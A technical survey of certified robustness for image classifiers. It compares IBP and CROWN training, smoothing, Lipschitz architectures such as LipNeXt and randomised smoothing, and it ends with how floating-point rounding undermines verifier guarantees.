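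Removing the defects from existing relaxations proved difficult. If CROWN always uses the line v when the sign of a ReLU's input is uncertain, the jump in the example disappears, but another appears where the upper end of the input range reaches zero. A further change makes the bounds continuous but much looser. Both versions trained worse than CROWN, and none of the modifications that Jovanović and colleagues tried beat IBP.

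### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and bends are the problem, smoothing them out should let tight relaxations outperform looser ones. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested this by replacing the loss at the current weights with its average over weights perturbed by normally distributed noise. They prove that the averaged loss has no jumps. In the example above, the bound would slope down around w = 0, and the gradient there would point back towards the better value. On a small network, noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶ was too small to remove CROWN's bad local minimum, 5 × 10⁻⁵ removed it, and 5 × 10⁻⁴ made the loss almost flat.

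The average can't be computed exactly, so the paper approximates it in two ways. One of them, PGPE (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration), needs no gradients. It evaluates the loss at 128 pairs of opposite perturbations and moves the weights towards whichever perturbation in each pair gives the lower loss. Training a three-layer network with about 5,000 weights this way took 304 GPU hours. The table compares networks trained with PGPE and with ordinary gradients, all checked by the same branch-and-bound verifier.

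| Dataset and ε | IBP, ordinary | CROWN, ordinary | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23 | 90.04 | 87.02 | 91.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23 | 66.69 | 74.00 | 74.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69 | 36.72 | 34.09 | 38.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72 | 22.97 | 21.75 | 22.19 |

With PGPE, CROWN beats IBP in every row, but at the two larger radii ordinary training with IBP is still the best of the four combinations. PGPE started from adversarially trained networks, whose interval bounds are usually very loose, while ordinary training started from random weights scaled to suit IBP. This put IBP at a disadvantage under PGPE, which may explain some of CROWN's lead there.

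The other approximation, randomised gradient smoothing (RGS), averages ordinary gradients at two perturbed points. It only doubles the computation needed for training and uses the same settings as ordinary training, which removes the problem of unequal starts. But it isn't a clean test of continuity, because the gradients on either side of a jump contain no information about the jump, so neither does their average. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS may not recover the gradient of the smoothed loss when the original loss has jumps.

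On CNN5, a five-layer network, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was 45.36 per cent with IBP, 53.16 with CROWN and 54.91 with CROWN and RGS. Changing the relaxation from IBP to CROWN added 7.8 points without any smoothing, and RGS added another 1.75. The paradox doesn't appear here. Jovanović and colleagues had observed it at 0.3 and 8/255, where the network has to be robust to much larger changes, and they didn't use a branch-and-bound verifier.

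At 8/255 the same network reached a certified accuracy of 29.12 per cent with IBP but only 25.25 with CROWN and RGS. Continuing from the IBP weights with CROWN and RGS gave 29.25 per cent, a gain well within the usual variation between runs. Balauca and colleagues suggest that at large radii many more ReLUs have inputs of uncertain sign, which makes certification much harder, and that networks then need stronger regularisation than CROWN provides. The network trained with CROWN and RGS alone withstood attacks on 25.93 per cent of the images, so a perfect verifier could add at most 0.68 points to its certified accuracy. It is therefore less robust than the IBP network, and any missing regularisation must have affected what it learned.

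### What is proven about IBP training

The smoother loss of IBP doesn't guarantee that training succeeds either. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) proves that IBP training can reach a state in which IBP certifies every training image, but only for two-class networks with one very wide hidden layer and random initial weights. The theorem also assumes that only the first layer is trained, that gradient descent takes infinitely small steps, and that no two training images have balls containing multiples of the same input.

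The theorem also limits ε to the order of

δ²λ₀² / (d^2.5 · n³)

or less, for n training images with d pixel values each. Here δ is the permitted probability of failure and λ₀ is a number that depends on the images and is at most about d/2. For CIFAR-10, this puts ε below 10⁻¹⁶, apart from a constant factor that the theorem leaves open. The usual 8/255 is about 0.03.

Wang and colleagues point out that above their limit no width is enough for the proof, unlike in the corresponding theorems for ordinary training, and they see this as a possible limitation of IBP training. The missing guarantee is not evidence that training fails, but the network they study does start badly at a large radius. The input to a first-layer neuron with 3,072 random weights of standard deviation 1 has a standard deviation of at most 55. At a radius of 8/255, the IBP interval extends about 77 on either side of this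 input, so for most neurons it includes zero before training begins. This is consistent with the common practice of starting training at ε = 0 and raising ε slowly.

### What tight bounds do to the weights

A successful optimiser could still produce inaccurate networks if tight bounds leave the weights too little freedom. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, studied this with a measure called propagation tightness. They define it for linear networks, which multiply the input by one weight matrix after another and have no ReLUs. For two matrices W₁ and W₂, it is

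τ = |W₂W₁|ε / (|W₂||W₁|ε),

where the bars replace every entry by its absolute value, ε stands for a list with one equal entry per input, and the division is separate for each output. The numerator is half the width of the true output range, and the denominator is half the width of the IBP range. If τ = 1, IBP is exact. For a ReLU network, the measure applies to a ball so small that no ReLU changes its mode.

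The networks n₁ and n₂ from the first section illustrate the definition. For x between 0 and 1, the input reaches each second-layer neuron by two paths. In n₁ the products of the weights along these paths are −3/4 and 1/4. They add up to −1/2, but IBP adds their absolute values and gets 1, so τ = 1/2. In n₂ both products are −1/4, so the sum has the same absolute value as the IBP result, 1/2, and τ = 1.

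IBP is exact on a two-layer linear network only if, for each input and output, the products of the weights along all the paths between them have the same sign. In a random network, the signs differ. With k hidden neurons and normally distributed weights, the true sum grows like √k and IBP's sum grows like k, so τ, the ratio of the true sum to IBP's, is roughly 1.25/√k, or about 1/8 for 100 neurons. Mao and colleagues prove that before training, τ falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, and that IBP training raises it.

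They also show how restrictive exactness is. Suppose a network must compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, which an image classifier might use to measure brightness and detect edges. If all its weights are nonzero, IBP can't be exact, because exactness would require the fourth coefficient to be positive when the other three are. With d inputs and d outputs, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs can be chosen freely, or 199 of 10,000 for d = 100. Zero weights avoid this problem, because a hidden layer can then pass x₁ and x₂ on separately without losing precision. This may partly explain why penalizing the absolute values of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero, helps certified training, as Kaulen and colleagues note.

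In experiments with ReLU networks, Mao and colleagues found that IBP training brings τ almost to 1. Methods that combine an attack with interval bounds perform better than IBP training but raise τ less, by an amount that depends on the size of the box and the weight of the interval loss. Training without IBP barely raises τ and produces more accurate but less robust networks.

The CNN5 networks of Balauca and colleagues give an idea of how much accuracy can be lost by training for tight bounds. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, standard accuracy was 54.92 per cent with IBP, 65.43 with CROWN and 67.03 with MTL-IBP. IBP also had the lowest certified accuracy, so at this radius its tighter bounds gave no advantage over training with looser bounds and using a good verifier.

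Over-regularisation explains why results differ between the radii better than the shape of the loss does. De Palma gave the interval loss in MTL-IBP a tiny weight at 2/255, where the method clearly beats IBP, but a large one at 8/255, where its advantage nearly vanishes. Large balls seem to require nearly the full regularisation towards tight bounds, which brings the full loss of accuracy.

The best reply is the existence theorem, which shows that a network can be accurate and have tight bounds everywhere. The sign conditions hold for linear networks, but a ReLU network can avoid them by computing the same function differently, as n₂ does. This may take more neurons. If so, over-regularisation comes from a shortage of capacity, and larger networks should be less over-regularised.

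### Larger networks and more data

Larger networks have higher certified accuracy. The results below for CNN5 and its wider version, CNN5-L, come from Balauca and colleagues. The CNN7 results come from the CTBENCH benchmark in the previous section.

| Network (number of weights) | IBP, 2/255 | MTL-IBP, 2/255 | CROWN with RGS, 2/255 | IBP, 8/255 | MTL-IBP, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN5 (281,000) | 45.36 | 53.81 | 54.91 | 29.12 | 29.62 |
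| CNN5-L (1.25 million) | not tested | 56.36 | 59.34 | not tested | not tested |
| CNN7 (17.2 million) | 55.99 | 64.41 | too costly | 35.28 | 35.41 |

Using about 60 times as many weights raises certified accuracy by between 10 and 11 points at 2/255 and by about 6 at 8/255. CNN7 is deeper as well as wider, but Mao and colleagues found that only extra width improves the best certified accuracy. They argue that bounds in a trained network lose precision wherever a layer maps many numbers to fewer.

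Extra width raises accuracy under attack more than certified accuracy. When CNN5 was widened to CNN5-L, MTL-IBP gained 2.6 points of certified accuracy and 3.9 points of accuracy under attack, while CROWN with RGS gained 4.4 and 5.1 points. So either some of the added robustness is real but the verifier can't prove it, or the attack missed some adversarial examples.

Limited network capacity can't fully explain the shortfall, although networks for these benchmarks have hardly grown since 2018, when Gowal and colleagues trained one about as large as CNN7. At 8/255, an adversarially trained CNN7 withstood attacks on almost 6 percentage points more of the images than the CNN7 that Melis and colleagues trained for certification. If those attacks are reliable, the architecture can represent a more robust classifier than certified training finds, though perhaps not one with tight bounds. At small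 radii, better tuning and the use of teachers with the student's architecture also raised certified accuracy without enlarging the network.

There is much less evidence about the role of data. Jovanović and colleagues trained on parts of their datasets and found the same paradox, but this shows only that the ranking of relaxations stays the same with less data. Generalisation is clearly a problem for adversarial training, since the TRADES network was far more robust on its training images than on the test images. Computing certified accuracy on the training images is an easy way to check whether certified networks have a similar gap. If it is far higher than on the test images, extra data is the obvious remedy. If it is hardly higher, the network has failed to fit the data it has, and more images are unlikely to help much.

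### Which explanations the experiments separate

| Experiment | What it separates |
|---|---|
| IBP and hBox on one architecture | a failed optimiser from a lack of capacity |
| loosened IBP with added jumps | discontinuity from looseness |
| CROWN with smoothing | an uneven loss, which costs accuracy at small radii, from whatever limits training at 8/255 |
| teachers and tuning on a fixed architecture | the training procedure from capacity, at small radii |
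| CNN5 and CNN5-L with the same method | capacity from the choice of loss, at 2/255 |

None of these experiments identifies the main cause at 8/255, where the shortfall is largest. Smoothed CROWN training on CNN7 would be informative, but Balauca and colleagues consider it infeasible because CROWN's bounds take too much computation.

An experiment that needs less compute would start from a task with a known solution. A researcher could take a CNN7 network with certified training at 8/255, keep only the images on which IBP certifies it, and label them with its predictions. This network has 100 per cent certified accuracy on the relabelled images by construction, so a CNN7 has enough capacity for the task. The researcher would then train a second CNN7 from random weights on some of these images. If IBP certifies it on far fewer of its training images, the optimiser has failed. If it does well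 on those images but poorly on the held-out ones, it needs more data. If it does well on both, the most likely obstacle on the real task is capacity. The retained images would be the easier ones, though, so a success would be weaker evidence than a failure.

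## Can robustness be built into the classifier itself?

Certified training adjusts an ordinary network until a verifier can bound its outputs on each ball. Two other designs get their certificates from the form of the classifier. A Lipschitz network has layers that can't stretch the distance between two inputs by more than a known factor, so its scores change slowly as the image changes. Randomised smoothing runs any classifier on many noisy copies of an image and returns the most frequent answer, and each answer's share of the results also changes slowly. Both designs work best with the l2 (Euclidean) norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

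### A certificate from the gap between two scores

Let L be the Lipschitz constant of a network's scores. A change of length r to the image then moves the list of scores by at most L · r, again in Euclidean distance. Suppose the top score leads the second by a gap M. The shortest way to close the gap is to lower the top score by M/2 and raise the second by M/2, which moves the list by √((M/2)² + (M/2)²) = M/√2. The answer therefore stays the same for every change to the image shorter than

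M / (√2 · L).

For example, suppose L = 1 and the scores are 3.1 for "dog", 2.6 for "cat" and lower for every other class. The gap is 0.5, so the certified radius is 0.5/1.414 = 0.354, or about 90/255. The usual l2 benchmarks on CIFAR-10 are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, which require gaps of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60, so this image is certified at the first two. One run of the network gives the gap, which determines whether the image is certified at any given radius.

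A large gap certifies only a small radius if L is large. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, gives an example from CIFAR-10. An ordinary network had a gap of 10.2 at one image, but a change of length 0.07 was enough to close it. A Lipschitz network had a certified radius of 0.24 at the same image.

Every network made of standard layers has a Lipschitz constant L, except those with attention layers, whose output can change at an unlimited rate. The easiest upper bound on L is the product of the layers' constants. For a weight matrix, the constant is its largest singular value, the largest factor by which it can lengthen an input. The product can be far too high. For example, one layer might double the first of two numbers and halve the second, and the next layer might do the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. But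 together they leave both numbers unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

### Orthogonal layers

Orthogonal matrices avoid this loss. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW is the identity matrix, so W rotates or reflects its input without changing its length. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the bound of 1 is exact however many matrices are multiplied.

The certificate holds if no singular value exceeds 1, but values below 1 make a layer's output change less than the certificate allows. If every layer shrinks some direction by 10 per cent, only 35 per cent of a difference in that direction remains after ten layers, and the gap between the scores shrinks with it.

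An ordinary training step would make an orthogonal matrix W non-orthogonal. Brau and colleagues describe three remedies. The first adds a penalty to the loss when WᵀW differs from the identity, but this keeps W only approximately orthogonal. The second computes W from unrestricted numbers with a formula that always returns an orthogonal matrix. In two dimensions, one such formula turns any number a into a rotation by the angle a, so training can adjust a freely. The third changes the optimiser so that it moves only from one orthogonal matrix to another. The software library *Orthogonium* (2026) offers orthogonal layers, which its developers report run about 10 per cent slower than ordinary convolutions on ImageNet.

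### Why ReLU wastes the permitted slope

With two classes, the best possible score is the distance from the image to the decision boundary, made negative on one side. The certificate then equals the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. This score changes at a rate of exactly 1 almost everywhere, so a network that can't reach that rate gives certificates smaller than the true distance.

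ReLU networks with restricted layers have this problem. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) study networks whose weight matrices have no singular value above 1 and whose activation functions have slopes between 0 and 1. They prove that such a network must be linear if its gradient has norm 1 almost everywhere. An inactive ReLU blocks any change in its input, so a ReLU network can keep the gradient norm at 1 only if it never uses the ReLU's nonlinearity.

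Limiting how much each layer can stretch distances can shrink the certified radii. For example, a network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its first layer maps x to the pair (x, −x), which stretches distances by √2, and the final addition can stretch them by √2 again. Dividing both layers by √2 brings them within the limit, but the network then computes |x|/2, which has half the slope, so every gap and every certified radius is half as large.

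Anil and colleagues also trained ReLU networks on MNIST, allowing a Lipschitz constant of up to 10. The networks' constants reached only about 8, and in the worst case about a tenth of the ReLUs were active on every image, so those units acted as linear functions on the data.

### GroupSort and what it can approximate

Anil and colleagues instead propose GroupSort, an activation function that divides a layer's neurons into groups and sorts the values in each group. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves the length of the vector. With groups of two, GroupSort is called MaxMin and returns the larger value followed by the smaller. If the first layer computes (x/√2, −x/√2), MaxMin returns (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). Subtracting the second value from the first and dividing by √2 gives |x| at full slope.

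Their main theorem is a universal approximation theorem for Lipschitz functions. On any closed and bounded set of inputs, MaxMin networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 can approximate every real-valued function whose constant is at most 1, to within any δ > 0. The classical universal approximation theorem doesn't imply this, because its constructions use very steep steps.

The proof relies on the fact that MaxMin computes maximums and minimums. Let f be the target.

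1. For any two inputs x and y, some linear function with slope at most 1 agrees with f at both.
2. Fix x and take the minimum of these linear functions over sufficiently many points y. The result is below f + δ everywhere and still equals f at x.
3. Take the maximum of these minimums over sufficiently many points x. The result is within δ of f everywhere.

The theorem gives another proof that there are robust networks whose robustness is easy to certify. The distance classifier of Yang and colleagues scores each class by the negative distance from the input to the nearest image of that class. Each score changes by at most the distance the input moves, so the gap between two scores changes by at most twice that distance. If the input is one of these images and the nearest image of another class is at distance D, the gap is D and the certified radius is D/2. GroupSort networks that approximate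 the scores to within δ still have a certified radius of D/2 − δ.

For l2, the theorem applies the Euclidean limit only to the first layer. In every later layer, it requires the absolute values of the weights in each row to add up to 1. Anil and colleagues leave open whether networks that obey the Euclidean limit in every layer, like those with orthogonal layers, are also universal. Their construction places two networks side by side, and stacking the networks' matrices can raise the largest singular value above 1.

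A ReLU layer can recover the lost slope if it also passes its input on directly. For example, x − 2 · ReLU(x) equals −|x|. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) proves that networks of such layers can approximate every real-valued function whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Brau and colleagues know of no general theorem for several outputs, although Anil and colleagues extend their own theorem to several outputs under the l-infinity norm.

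### The l-infinity norm needs other neurons

Under the l-infinity norm, every score can move by L · r at once, so the certified radius is M/(2L). A linear layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 if the absolute values of each neuron's weights add up to at most 1. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) shows that this limit severely restricts standard networks, which alternate such layers with activation functions that act on each neuron separately.

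One of their examples is the logical OR. Take a black image with d pixels, labelled "no", and the d images that have exactly one white pixel, labelled "yes". Any two of these images differ by 1 in some pixel, so the distance classifier has a certified radius of 1/2 at each. For a standard Lipschitz network, the limit follows from a short calculation:

1. For each neuron, add up how far its value on each of the d "yes" images is from its value on the black image. In the first layer, pixel i contributes at most the absolute value of its weight, so the total is at most 1.
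2. An activation function with slope at most 1 can't increase the total. The next layer weights the totals of its inputs by numbers whose absolute values add up to at most 1, so its totals are also at most 1. The same applies to every later layer and to the two class scores.
3. The difference between the two scores therefore has a total of at most 2. If the correct class leads by M on all the images, this difference has to change by at least 2M for each of the d images. So 2M · d ≤ 2, and M is at most 1/d.

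The certified radius is at most 1/(2d). For an image with 784 pixels, that is 0.0006, about a sixth of one step between stored pixel values. Zhang and colleagues prove the same limit for every non-constant function of d binary inputs whose output doesn't depend on their order. Changing the activation function doesn't raise this limit. They also show that when a standard Lipschitz network approximates the maximum of d numbers between 0 and 1, its worst-case error is at least 1/2 − 1/(2d), while always answering 1/2 gives an error of at most 1/2.

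A MaxMin network can compute a maximum by comparing numbers in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, but this takes many layers. Zhang and colleagues prove that it can't approximate the maximum of d numbers with log₂ d or fewer layers, so it needs at least ten for 784 pixels. Earlier MaxMin networks had no more than four layers because deeper ones were hard to train.

An l-infinity distance neuron avoids the problem. It stores a point w and a constant b, and computes

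‖x − w‖∞ + b,

the largest difference between x and w in any coordinate, plus b. Moving x by r changes this distance by at most r, so the constant is 1. If every coordinate of w is −1 and b is −1, the neuron returns the maximum of its inputs when they lie between 0 and 1. For the inputs 0.2 and 0.7, it computes 1.7 − 1 = 0.7. Two layers of these neurons can represent every function of binary inputs.

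SortNet, the architecture that Zhang and colleagues build from this idea, uses all the differences instead of only the largest. Each neuron sorts them and computes a weighted sum, in which the k-th largest has weight (1 − ρ)ρᵏ⁻¹, with ρ between 0 and 1. Sorting would make training slow, so the program instead drops each difference with probability ρ and takes the largest one left. This is the k-th largest if it is kept and the k − 1 larger ones are dropped. The probability of that equals its weight, so the average result is the weighted sum.

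On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is more than four points above the best result of certified training for ReLU networks, but at 2/255 it is 56.94 per cent, about eight points below the best such result.

### From LiResNet to LipNeXt

For l2, the main difficulty was scaling to larger networks. Deep networks usually consist of residual blocks, which compute x + g(x), where g is a small network. If g has Lipschitz constant K, the simplest bound for the block is 1 + K. This bound is exact only if x and g(x) can both change by the greatest possible amount in the same direction, which is unlikely with many dimensions. Twelve blocks with K = 1 would have a combined bound of 2¹², or 4,096.

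Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, made g linear and put the activation functions between the blocks. In this design, called LiResNet, each block is a single linear map, so a program can estimate its Lipschitz constant directly. They also changed the training loss to raise every wrong class's score by up to the amount that class could gain on the correct one within the ball, so the network has to keep a margin over all the wrong classes at once. LiResNet was the first network with deterministic certificates on full-size ImageNet photographs. It certified 35.0 per cent of them at an l2 radius of 36/255, with a standard accuracy of 45.6 per cent.

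Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, replaced convolutions, which are costly to make orthogonal. They prove that a convolution on a single channel, with wrap-around at the image's edges, preserves all lengths only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution merely shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore mixes neighbouring positions by shifting. Each block does the following:

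1. It adds a learned number to each position, so that the network can tell positions apart.
2. It multiplies the channels at each position by an orthogonal matrix R, shifts a sixteenth of them by one position in each of the four directions, and multiplies by Rᵀ.
3. It multiplies the result by a second orthogonal matrix, adds biases and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.

No step can increase a distance. Without the shifts, standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 85.0 to 62.2 per cent.

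The optimiser updates each orthogonal matrix X by multiplying it by the exponential of a small matrix A with Aᵀ = −A. The exponential of such a matrix is always a rotation. Computing it exactly would take too long, but the first terms, I + A + A²/2, are accurate enough when A is very small. After each pass through the data, the program replaces X with the nearest orthogonal matrix to remove accumulated errors.

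A network with 32 blocks and 4,096 channels has two matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 weights per block, or about a billion weights in total. With 5,792 channels it has about two billion. The next table gives the CIFAR-10 results in per cent, with certified accuracy under each l2 radius.

| Network | Weights | Generated images | Standard | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 49 million | no | 81.3 | 66.9 | not given | not given |
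| LiResNet | 49 million | yes | 82.1 | 70.1 | not given | not given |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

The "generated images" are additional training images from a diffusion model, which learns to produce pictures by removing noise. Without them, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million weights lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Adding them raised certified accuracy at radius 108/255 by 11.6 points for a network of the same size. Poor generalisation therefore accounts for a substantial part of the shortfall in l2 Lipschitz networks. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set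 added about 5 per cent to certified accuracy, so further gains will need rapidly growing amounts of data.

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two radii. Each cell gives standard and then certified accuracy.

| Network | Weights | l2 radius 36/255 | l2 radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | under 90 million | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 52.3 / 40.7 | not given |
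| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

BRONet is a convolutional network from 2025 with orthogonal layers. At radius 36/255, LipNeXt leads it by only half a point, despite having more than 20 times as many weights. LipNeXt used no generated images here, and the CIFAR-10 results suggest that it would gain from them. At radius 1, the advance over LiResNet is much larger. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion weights still raised certified accuracy by about one point at each radius.

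### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing puts no restriction on the network. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and asks which class the base classifier, the network it starts from, would choose most often. Let p_A be the probability of that class and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the most frequent class stays the same within the l2 radius

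R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.05, this gives 0.25 · (1.28 + 1.64) = 0.73.

A flat boundary between two classes shows where the formula comes from. If the image is at distance r from the boundary, the noisy image stays on the same side with probability p_A = Φ(r/σ), so r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). The formula gives exactly this distance, because p_B = 1 − p_A and so Φ⁻¹(p_B) = −Φ⁻¹(p_A).

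Brau and colleagues explain that the general case is also a Lipschitz certificate. For any base classifier, Φ⁻¹ of each class's probability changes at a rate of at most 1/σ as the image changes. So the gap between two of these values changes at a rate of at most 2/σ, and dividing the gap by 2/σ gives R.

Nobody can calculate the probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates them:

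1. It runs the network on a small batch of noisy copies, typically 100, and picks the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. It runs the network on a large batch of new copies, typically 100,000, and counts the votes for the candidate.
3. From the count, it computes a lower bound p on the candidate's true probability. The bound is wrong with a probability of at most 0.1 per cent.
4. If p is above 1/2, it returns the candidate with the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p), since the runner-up's probability can't exceed 1 − p. Otherwise it abstains.

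If σ = 0.5 and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies vote for "dog", p is about 0.989 and the radius is 0.5 · 2.29 = 1.15. Even a unanimous vote gives a finite radius, because p is then 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, and the radius is 3.81σ.

The 0.1 per cent is the chance of drawing a misleading sample of noise for a given image. In 1,000 certified images, the procedure would on average overstate the radius for at most one. The LipNeXt paper argues that this makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical. The LiResNet paper, by Hu and colleagues, adds that the number of copies grows exponentially as the permitted failure rate falls. The formula for a unanimous vote contradicts this, since using 200,000 copies instead of 100,000 gives the same radius with a failure probability of one in a million. Certifying a larger radius at the same σ does require many more copies. Ten times as many raise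 the unanimous limit only from 3.81σ to 4.35σ.

Another limitation is that the certificate applies to the true majority vote under noise, which a program must estimate from a new sample when it receives an altered image. Near the edge of the certified ball, the vote may be almost tied, and the program may then abstain.

### Removing the noise before classifying

A large σ allows a large radius, but ordinary networks classify noisy images badly. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, instead removed the noise with an existing diffusion model and passed the cleaned image to an existing classifier. The proof still applies because it holds for any base classifier, and the denoiser and classifier together form one.

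For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues used the classifier BEiT-large and reported a certified accuracy of 71 per cent at an l2 radius of 0.5. They tested 1,000 of the 50,000 validation images, so this figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points. BEiT-large labels 88.6 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, according to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which follows the same set-up.

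When a diffusion model denoises an image, it estimates the noise slightly wrong, so the result differs from the images the classifier was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier on errors of this kind chosen to be hard for it, and reports new best certified accuracies under l2 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Why the l-infinity radius shrinks as images grow

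Changing each of d pixel values by ε produces a change of Euclidean (l2) length ε√d, so an l2 certificate of radius R guarantees an l-infinity radius of only R/√d. The factor √d is about 55 for CIFAR-10 images and about 388 for 224 × 224 ImageNet photographs, which have 150,528 pixel values. An l2 radius of 1 therefore gives an l-infinity radius of 4.6/255 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.66/255 on ImageNet, which is less than the gap between adjacent stored pixel values.

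More noise could make up for this in principle. To certify 8/255 under l-infinity on ImageNet, smoothing would need an l2 radius of 12.2. A unanimous vote among 100,000 noisy copies certifies a radius of at most 3.81σ, so σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the whole range from black to white. Zhang and colleagues cite several proofs that smoothing can't give useful l-infinity certificates beyond a radius on the order of 1/√d.

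The loss is smaller when neighbouring pixels carry the same information, as in the enlarged digits of Shafahi and colleagues. A classifier that averages each block of b × b identical pixels can tolerate b times as much noise, which cancels the growth of √d. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are only partly redundant, so a higher resolution helps less.

### Choosing between the two designs

| | Lipschitz network | Randomised smoothing |
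|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | certain, if the program computes L and the scores correctly | wrong with a small, chosen probability per image |
| Network runs per certificate | 1 | about 100,000 |
| Base classifier | must have restricted layers | any, including existing ones |
| Certified accuracy on ImageNet, l2 | 41.2% at radius 0.14 (36/255); 22.4% at radius 1 | 71% at radius 0.5 |

Smoothing is far ahead in accuracy. It certifies more images than LipNeXt even at a radius more than three times as large, and a larger radius cannot raise a classifier's certified accuracy. Part of this lead exists because smoothing can use a classifier that is already right on 88.6 per cent of photographs, while LipNeXt has to learn under its restrictions and classifies 57.0 per cent correctly.

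The difference in computation is just as large. LiResNet certified all 50,000 validation images in less than a minute. Smoothing with 100,000 copies per image would take five billion runs of the network, so researchers usually test it on 500 or 1,000 images. A Lipschitz network can attach a certificate to every answer it gives in use, whereas smoothing is practical mainly when the answer isn't needed immediately.

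### l2 and l-infinity scores are not comparable

LipNeXt's 81.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 is not directly comparable with the 35.84 per cent of certified training at 8/255, because the two radii describe different sets of images. The l2 ball of radius 36/255 allows an attacker to change one pixel value by 36 steps or all 3,072 values by 0.65 steps each. The l-infinity ball of radius 8/255 allows a change of 8 steps in every value at once, a Euclidean length of 1.74, more than twelve times 36/255.

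Neither certificate implies the other. A proof for the l-infinity ball of radius 8/255 covers every change with an l2 length of up to 8/255, but not a change of 36/255 to a single pixel value. On CIFAR-10, an l2 certificate needs a radius of at least 111/255 to cover the l-infinity ball of radius 2/255. The largest LipNeXt network certifies 55.8 per cent of CIFAR-10 images at an l2 radius of 108/255, just short of that radius, while certified training reaches about 65 per cent at 2/255 under l-infinity. LipNeXt's certificates also cover larger changes concentrated on a few pixels, which the l-infinity certificates do not.

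## What does a certificate leave unproved?

A certificate proves that a mathematical function gives the same answer for every input in one epsilon-ball. The proof may not hold for the classifier in use, which is a computer program with rounding errors. It also does not cover changes to the input that no epsilon-ball contains, or show that the answer is correct.

### Exact proofs about programs that round

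Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while networks run in floating-point arithmetic. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how an attacker can exploit the difference. They trained robust networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and certified them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They dimmed a certified image until MIPVerify could barely certify it. They then found the image in its ball where the correct class had the smallest lead, and randomly changed that image's pixels by about 2 × 10⁻⁷ until rounding errors changed the network's answer. The dimmed image and the altered one together refuted the certificate. PyTorch, a widely used software library, can compute the same layer in several ways that round differently, and they found such pairs for each one they tested.

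Interval methods usually account for rounding error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the exact output always lies between the bounds. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, object that users rely on the output the computer calculates, which may lie outside these bounds. They call a verifier theoretically sound if it bounds the exact output, and practically sound if it bounds every output that the deployed program can produce.

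The calculated output depends on the number format and the order of the additions. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, because the 1 is lost in rounding, but 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. Szász and colleagues built neurons that compute such sums and used them as hidden switches in an MNIST network. One version classified 98.11 per cent of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. Another version depended on the order of additions, and on one graphics processor its accuracy was 0.11 per cent when it processed images one at a time and 98.11 per cent when it processed them in groups of ten.

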